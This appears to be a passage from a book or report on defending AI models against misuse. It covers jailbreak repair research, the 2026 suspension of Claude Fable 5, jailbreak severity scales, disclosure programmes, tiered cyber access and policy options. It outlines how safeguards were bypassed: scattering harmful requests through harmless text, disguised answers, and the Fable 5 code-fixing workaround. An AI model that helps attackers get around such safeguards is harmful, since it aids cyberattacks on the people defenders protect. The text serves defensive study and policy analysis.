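A patch helps against the attack it blocks, but whether it makes the whole system safer depends on how many other flaws there are and how quickly attackers find them. In Anderson's example, a defender could fix 10,000 bugs and still have only a 1 per cent chance of fixing the one that the attacker had found.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied the lifespan of *zero-days*, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. They obtained data on more than 200 of them from a private group that developed attacks between 2002 and 2016. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter stayed secret for less than about 18 months, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. The median time to turn a flaw into a working attack was 22 days,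 so a few weeks of work could give an attacker a method that worked for years.

They also estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of such flaws in a year. If that is typical, a flaw that a defender finds and fixes will seldom be one that an attacker holds. But the stockpile may have contained flaws that were unusually hard to find. In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws reported to software makers and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

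In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Rescorla asked whether searching for software flaws was worthwhile. He found no clear evidence that it was reducing the number left to find. If it isn't, publishing a flaw mainly alerts attackers to it, since many customers never install the patch.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reported more encouraging results in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security, through 15 versions over seven and a half years. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 (62 per cent) were already in the first of these versions. Half of those 87 were found in the first 2.6 years, and the other half took nearly five more years. The rate of discovery therefore roughly halved, as we would expect if the old flaws were running out.

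Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking for vulnerabilities, and Ozment and Schechter had no direct measure of that. The improvement was slow even in favourable conditions. At the end of the study, 61 per cent of the code was still original, so years of repairs had accumulated in it. The other 53 vulnerabilities came in with later changes. Patching makes software safer if engineers remove flaws faster than they add them, and a company that keeps rewriting its product may never do so.

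### Repairing jailbreaks

AI models change much faster than OpenBSD did. A developer may release a new one every few months, and wording that bypassed the last model's safeguards may or may not work on the next. If each patch blocked only one of the countless possible wordings, patching would achieve very little.

One patch can block many wordings of the same attack. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Alwin Peng and colleagues tested how quickly a developer could react to a new kind of jailbreak. They took one successful example, had a language model write many variations on it, and trained a classifier on them. With a single example of each strategy, the best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold. For modified versions that differed more from the examples, the reduction was more than 15-fold.

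Those experiments started with an example in hand, but a developer has to find one among millions of conversations. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Julien Piet and colleagues tested detectors on ten months of real conversations with chatbots. A detector trained only once got worse as new jailbreaks appeared. When they retrained it every week on its own judgements, with no new human labels, the share of jailbreaks it missed fell from 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent, with one false positive per thousand harmless requests. Jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up, but most of the people writing them were probably casual users. Someone deliberately trying to beat the detector could change tactics faster.

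*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) analysed 32 papers on jailbreaks and found that later methods largely combined tricks from earlier ones. Training a model on varied combinations of these tricks made it more resistant to attacks it hadn't seen. If the number of basic tricks is limited, developers can make progress against them, much as OpenBSD's developers did against their old bugs.

Anthropic repaired its classifiers by removing a weakness that many attacks shared. Attackers had got past the first version by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, describes a new classifier that reads each answer together with the request that produced it. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the new system without finding a universal jailbreak. It also produced fewer false positives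 than the first version, refusing only about 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests.

Developers need to keep searching for jailbreaks after fixing the known ones, because OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra after the old ones had stopped working. Fixing them is still an improvement if each new jailbreak takes more effort to find. AISI's tests suggest that this can happen, since the time needed to find one rose from ten minutes to seven hours between two models. However, two models are much weaker evidence than seven years of records on one operating system.

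### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute over one reported bypass took a leading AI model offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. By 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the White House that people might be able to bypass Fable's safeguards, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and competes with it.

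Anthropic privately showed a paper on the bypass to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers gave three Claude models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

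Officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company described it differently in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

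The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to the models. The rule also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

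The government gave several reasons. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. A better classifier on Fable would not have addressed that suspected access.

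David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Sacks thought the refusal was inconsistent with Anthropic's reputation for caution. Another official described the order as a last resort.

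Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, because weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 had matched Fable's results in its tests. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside specialists made a similar case. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of them signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other commercial and open models could reproduce the findings. Moussouris notes, however, that her fellow signatories hadn't read the paper.

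Senator Mark Warner thought that export limits on AI models might sometimes be justified, but wanted clear rules and a transparent process. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. Some of the order's critics also blamed Anthropic. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the supposed jailbreak wasn't one, but that Anthropic should still have taken the model down.

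Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique almost every time but also produces more false positives. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but the extra false positives support her second prediction.

The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

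Withdrawing a model is the fastest way to stop attackers from exploiting a flaw in its safeguards, because nobody has to understand the flaw first. But suspending Mythos 5 also stopped companies from using it to find flaws in their own software. If Anthropic's comparison was right, the suspension improved security very little, since an attacker could do the same things with Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout.

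### Scoring a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to decide how serious the bypass was. In July Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on the total of its four scores.

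- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond other available tools.
- *Breadth* is how many different tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can find or obtain it.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level, for example if the weakness will take a long time to fix, but they may not lower it.

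In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It uses nearly the same four factors under slightly different names and scores each from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the other two likelihood. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that capability gain sets both a lower and an upper limit for the rest. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

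Suppose a prompt posted on a public forum makes a model find software flaws and write malware. It works on two unrelated kinds of task, a novice can use it with little effort, and anyone can look it up, so it scores 3 on each of the last three factors. The capability gain depends on what else the attacker could use.

| Alternatives available to the attacker | Capability gain | Other three scores | Plain total |
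|---|---|---|---|
| Free models that do the same work equally well | 0 | 3 + 3 + 3 | 9 |
| Nothing comparable, and the jailbroken model performs as if it had no safeguards | 3 | 3 + 3 + 3 | 12 |

A secret jailbreak that takes an expert weeks to use but unlocks abilities that no other tool offers might score 3 for capability gain, 1 for scope, 1 for ease of deployment and 0 for ease of discovery, a total of 5. Simple addition would rank the useless public prompt in the first row well above it. The extra harm from a jailbreak is roughly the number of attackers who use it multiplied by the extra harm each can do, so a prompt that doesn't help any attacker do more harm adds none, however many people have it. Capability gain therefore has to be able to override the other scores.

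A jailbreak's score can fall even if nobody fixes it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have scored highly. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same behaviour would score zero. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months in cybersecurity, many high scores will not last long.

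If one company sells a capable model with weak safeguards, this moving baseline makes jailbreaks of its competitors' models score as less severe, because attackers could use that company's model anyway. The competitors then have less reason to fix the flaws. A score also describes only one jailbreak, and the officials who saw Amazon's report were partly worried about what else might get through. A capability gain of zero for Amazon's technique would not have addressed that worry. According to CyberScoop, the officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

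### Telling the developer or telling everyone

The repair cycle depends on people reporting the flaws they find. Many software companies pay people who report flaws (a *bug bounty*) and promise not to sue or punish those who test in good faith (a *safe harbour*). Researchers typically keep a flaw secret for a limited time, often 90 days, and then publish it whether or not the company has fixed it.

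Evidence from software supports both publishing flaws and keeping them secret. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that publishing a flaw made the software's maker about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, in *Before We Knew It* (2012), found that attacks using the flaws they studied increased by up to 100,000 times after publication. Those attacks had already gone on for an average of 312 days before publication, so secrecy hadn't protected the first victims either.

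AI developers have much less consistent arrangements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from researchers they have accepted. Those researchers must sign agreements not to disclose their findings without permission, even after the developer has fixed the weakness. It's unclear whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

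People who test a model without an invitation may be breaking its usage policy, and safe harbours often don't clearly cover them. A researcher could lose an account or face legal action for reporting a serious problem. Some publish their jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them, which gives attackers a working method before the developer has started on a patch, and others could sell theirs.

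The Fable 5 episode led Anthropic to open another reporting channel. Anyone can now report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 without a secrecy agreement, and researchers can tell other affected companies and publish at an agreed time. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, so researchers get only credit, even for weeks of work. Google argues that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because repairs take long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as the work on rapid response found.

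They propose that researchers keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but be allowed to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed deadline. In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, score them, warn every affected developer at once and publish how long repairs take. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows the problem well but has a stake in how developers treat outside testers.

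A deadline works less well if the jailbreak also affects open-weight models, because the copies people have downloaded will still be vulnerable when the deadline passes.

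## Designing AI controls on the assumption that some will be bypassed

Even a developer that repairs breaches quickly will lose some safeguards permanently. A control stops working when somebody publishes a way around it or offers the same capability without it. A designer can estimate in advance how much of a burden each control will impose and how long it will last, and can decide what should already be in place when it stops working.

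| Control | What ends its usefulness | What should be ready by then |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a hosted model | a published jailbreak | monitoring and a quick way to retrain the classifier |
| Access for vetted users only | a comparable open-weight model | repairs to the software that attackers could target |
| Secrecy of the weights | theft or a leak | safeguards outside the company, such as screening of DNA orders |

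Retraining a classifier may take days, but repairing the world's software takes months and stockpiling vaccines takes years. The software repairs and the stockpiling therefore have to start before the control is bypassed.

### Keeping the weights and lending the model

Shevlane (2022) coined the term "structured access" for keeping a model's weights private while letting people use the model remotely. He compared it to giving people a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

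His alternative was to publish a model but withhold some of the details. He thought this could not work for dual-use technology, because no amount of information enables only good uses. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final code needed to generate text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could do nothing with the model as published, but anyone who found substitute code online had full use of it.

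Structured access needs two kinds of control. *Use controls* govern who may use the model, for what and how much. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from altering the model or building their own copy, which would let them bypass the use controls. OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 was an early example of structured access. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (such as extracting keywords), those it banned (such as spam) and those it judged case by case. It could monitor traffic, cut off customers who broke the rules and change the rules later.

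### How a defender gets access

Tiered access goes further by giving different users different capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, because it expected the model's hacking abilities to spread soon to developers less committed to safety. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to Fortune (2026), along with access for roughly 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and added about 150 more organisations in June.

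In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second scheme for security professionals. The help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | analysing malware, investigating break-ins, confirming flaws | organisations and individuals | no default limit | two days |
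| Red Team | authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | organisations | 75 | two weeks |
| Specialized | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | organisations | 25 | none |

A company that tests other firms' networks would normally apply for the Red Team tier. It goes through these steps.

1. An administrator proves their own identity and gives the company's legal name, address and registration number.
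2. The company provides evidence of its work that Anthropic can check independently, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for reporting a flaw.
3. It declares that it carries out background checks, controls the devices its staff use and has logins that resist phishing.
4. Anthropic decides. The US government helps to review applications for the Specialized tier.
5. The administrator turns on access for named staff in a separate workspace. If the company exceeds its limit, every workspace loses access until the number falls.
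6. Anthropic keeps records of use so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations have an exemption. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

Approval covers work on the company's own systems. The company needs a second approval to work for clients, and the clients are not allowed to send prompts to the model themselves. Extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage remain forbidden in every tier.

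The tiers make a large difference to what a user can do. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten hacking challenges, five times each, under each tier's safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt for an ordinary user. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

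OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary use. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models that specialise in hacking, the most capable of which, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, which makes a stolen password useless on its own. Smaller organisations can also hire an approved security firm to use the models for them. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that access stays with the firm and that safeguards can include logging, a defined scope for each test and human oversight.

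These schemes also let a developer sell a model before it has a precise filter, because the people a crude filter hinders most can apply for access through the scheme. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level hacking abilities to everyone. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with an unusually wide safety margin in its filter.

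### Impostors, small defenders and the power to choose

An identity check confirms who a person is but can't show what they intend to do. Anthropic also relies on companies to describe their own security honestly. A state with $10 million to spend could set up a genuine security firm that passes the checks, much as chip smugglers used front companies. It could also recruit somebody at a firm that has already passed, or steal their login. Any of these methods could give the attacker a Red Team account, leaving little need for a jailbreak.

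The number of approved people matters as much as the quality of the checks. If 200 organisations each fill 25 places, 5,000 people have access. If one person in 10,000 would misuse it or lose control of their account, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the group includes at least one such person. But Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. At the same rate, two million approved users would include about 200 who misuse their access or lose control of their account.

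Vetting users adds a risk of punishment for misuse, which filters on a public chatbot hardly do. Approved users have given their real names, and the developer has records of what most of them did. This should deter an employee with a career to lose, but not a foreign agent.

Small defenders may lose out. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, points out that large companies get a head start, but they depend on free software whose maintainers receive the bug reports and have no security budget. Part of this objection is out of date, because maintainers can now apply for Anthropic's Defense tier and for Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* also promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, and Anthropic created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according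 to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). But individuals still can't apply for the tiers with the fewest restrictions, and credits don't give volunteers more time to write repairs.

The third complaint is about power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company that is refused access may lose business to a competitor that gets it, and the developers profit from the sales. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but its help page describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

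Shevlane anticipated this criticism and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, just as the law, not the shopkeeper, sets the age for buying alcohol. He also doubted that publishing a model distributes power, because it lets everyone use the model without giving anyone a say in how others use it. Those who gain most may be those who already have money, data or legal authority. He gives the example of handcuffs, which became cheap without giving ordinary people the power to arrest anyone.

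His reply works only if somebody outside the company sets the rules. The US government's role in the Specialized tier is a start, but it means foreign defenders now depend on that government as well as on a company. The US order of June 2026 had already shown how suddenly they could lose access.

### Controls that buy time

OpenAI tried an early form of delay with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the largest version to mass-produce fake news, so it published a small version first and larger ones in stages. The largest came out in November, after OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had used about $50,000 worth of computing to train their own version, which they published. Shevlane considers this kind of *staged release* a very imprecise control, because the smaller models were worse at everything,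 not just at writing fake news.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why such delays don't last. Toner distinguishes two things a government might want to control. One is the frontier, meaning the most capable model at any given time. Training it requires a huge number of chips, so governments can see who is doing it. The other is a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. The first model to reach that level may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it falls so quickly that a model with the same capability may run on a gaming computer within a couple of years.

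Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. Governments can lengthen it at either end, by testing models early for signs of danger or by delaying the release of open-weight equivalents. They can use the time to screen orders for dangerous materials, stockpile protective equipment, prepare factories to make vaccines quickly and help power companies improve their security. She admits that these are a non-specialist's illustrations, and that the buffers may be too short if AI advances very fast.

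Jamie Bernardi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that as AI becomes cheaper to develop, society can't rely only on restricting what models do, and must also reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread. They described three kinds of measure, which avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For an attack on a hospital's computers, these might be a credible threat of prosecution, software without known flaws, and backups that let doctors keep working.

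### What six months are worth

A restriction that only delays attackers is worth its cost only if defenders make good enough use of the delay. Suppose a model could find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and its developer restricts it for six months, after which attackers get an equally good model. Each flaw still unfixed at that point causes $50,000 of damage on average. The restriction costs legitimate users $25 million a month in lost or slower work, or $150 million in total.

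| Flaws repaired per month | Repaired in six months | Damage avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,200 | $60 million | loss of $90 million |
| 500 | 3,000 | $150 million | break even |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | $300 million | gain of $150 million |

The break-even rate is the monthly cost divided by the damage avoided per repair, or $25 million ÷ $50,000 = 500 repairs a month, however long the restriction lasts. If defenders repair only 200 a month, extending the restriction to a year doubles the loss. The example leaves out the value of the delay, which could be considerable if the attacks would have killed people or caused damage for years.

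Early results suggest that fixing flaws is now harder than finding them. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, Glasswing's partners and Anthropic together found about 135,000 flaws, but just over 9,300 patches had been released by early October. If each patch repairs one flaw, about 7 per cent had been repaired. The true share is uncertain because the figures come from a survey of some of the partners, and many of the flaws are minor. But Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws are now the bottleneck, so paying for more repairs may do more good than a longer restriction.

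Accurate reports of software flaws also help, because maintainers waste less time on false ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a review of 27 projects in which maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws found with AI models and confirmed 95 per cent of them.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

A developer that accepts some bypasses has to show that the remaining risk is low enough. It can do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Joshua Clymer and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). In their example, the developer first measures how much effort testers need to get past the safeguards. It then estimates how many people would attempt serious misuse, how many would give up when faced with that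 much effort, and how much the assistant would help the rest.

In simplified form, the number of additional successful attacks a year is

N × w × g

N is the number of serious attempts a year, w is the share of attackers willing to make the effort to get past the safeguards, and g is how much the unrestricted assistant adds to an attacker's chance of success. Suppose 20 people a year try to make a weapon, 10 per cent of them would make that effort, and the assistant raises their chance of success from 0.5 to 2 per cent, so g is 1.5 percentage points. There would then be 20 × 0.1 × 0.015 = 0.03 additional successes a year, or one every 33 years. Without safeguards, w would be 1 and there would be one about every three years. The developer multiplies the number of additional successes a year by the harm from each to get the expected harm, then compares that with a limit it set beforehand.

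This improves on reporting only that a jailbreak took seven hours, because it connects the hours to a decision. The developer can also repeat the calculation after release. Clymer and colleagues simulate what would happen if somebody published a jailbreak, so the developer can see how quickly it must respond.

That simulation assumes that the published jailbreak does not change how often people try, which is hard to believe. If the jailbreak stays open for a tenth of a year and attempts continue at the usual rate, the expected number of successes that year rises from 0.03 to 0.057. If publicity multiplies attempts by five while it is open, the number rises to 0.177, about six times the original figure. DeCSS, a published program that turned millions of DVD owners into potential copiers, suggests that the second assumption is often closer to the truth.

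The other inputs are also uncertain. Hardly anybody has tried to make a biological weapon with an AI model, so N and g are expert guesses, and a tenfold error in either changes the answer tenfold. Testers can measure the effort that determines w, but only for attackers as skilled as themselves. A safety case of this kind is therefore more convincing for common crimes, where the guesses can be corrected using police records, than for rare catastrophes.

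### Four policies

Some people doubt that developers' own controls are enough. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that governments should keep dangerous AI from terrorists, much as they do with fissile material. Toner summarises their plan as tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that could be catastrophically misused and building safeguards into the models. The case for it is that one attack could kill thousands or millions of people, that the best chips are as hard to make as enriched uranium, and that controls on nuclear material have held up better than almost anyone expected.

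Toner replies with a thought experiment in which the uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Control over a fixed AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that even nuclear control, which had a physical bottleneck, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Toner accepts export controls on chips for a different purpose, to limit how many organisations can train the most advanced models.

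The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so email filters and banks are better placed to stop the fraud. Those defences work whichever model the criminal used. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Resilience has the opposite weakness to access control, because some attacks succeed before defenders learn to stop them. Banks deal with fraud this way, but it is a bad way to deal with pandemics, because even one would do too much harm.

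Nick Bostrom considered the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example would be a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from household materials. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 800 such people alive today, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom concluded that surviving such a discovery might require constant surveillance of everyone and much stronger global government. He does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, but his argument is hard to fault on its own terms.

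The main objection is that mass surveillance could also lead to catastrophe. A government that can watch everybody all the time can also make itself impossible to remove, a danger Bostrom acknowledges. The people doing the watching would also be insiders, with the risks that Fuchs, Ivins and Hanssen illustrate.

The last option is not to build technologies that nobody can contain. In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had worked towards creating mirror bacteria, warned against doing so in *Science*. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in natural life, so immune systems might not recognise them. In October 2025, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Its supporters worry mainly about losing control of AI,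 but the same reasoning applies to misuse, because nobody can steal or jailbreak a model that was never trained. As long as training requires vast data centres, governments could also check whether other countries were complying with a ban.

Abstaining from building a model works only if everyone capable of building it abstains, and the profits from a model tempt governments and companies far more than mirror bacteria do. Abstaining would also deny defenders a tool that has already found more than 100,000 software flaws. And developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Partial abstention avoids some of these difficulties. A developer can build the model but leave dangerous biology out of its training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

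### How much harm one success can do

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different dangers. The share of harmful attempts that a safeguard can let through is

T ÷ (N × s × H)

T is the harm a society will accept in a year, N is the number of attempts, s is the chance that an attacker who gets past the safeguard then succeeds, and H is the harm from each success. The figures in the two rows below are invented, except for the harm from a pandemic, which is roughly the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths in the first two years of Covid-19.

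| | Attempts a year (N) | Chance of success (s) | Harm per success (H) | Accepted harm (T) | Tolerable leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 million | 10% | $1,000 | $10 million | 10% |
| Pandemic agent | 100 | 1% | 15 million deaths | 10 deaths | 1 in 1.5 million |

A filter that misses one fraudster in ten is good enough for stopping fraud, and spending heavily to improve it would be a waste. It would be far too weak against someone making a pandemic agent. Nobody could test whether a filter was strong enough for that purpose, because the test would require about 4.5 million independent attempts without a single success.

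Other safeguards can lower the standard that a model's controls must meet. If screening of DNA orders and similar checks stopped 99 per cent of the attackers who got past the model, and faster vaccines prevented nine-tenths of the deaths, the tolerable leak rate would rise to one in 1,500. A developer could manage the roughly 4,500 failed bypass attempts needed to test that. Access controls and resilience therefore complement each other against this kind of threat, because each lowers the standard the other must meet to an achievable level.

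Much of the disagreement is about s. Supporters of resilience tend to think s is low, because an attacker with perfect instructions still needs materials, skill and time. If a future model could guide a novice so well that s came close to 1, and the other defences had not improved, the tolerable leak rate would be one in 150 million. No vetting scheme or filter could plausibly achieve that, so the choice would be between the surveillance Bostrom describes and not building the model.
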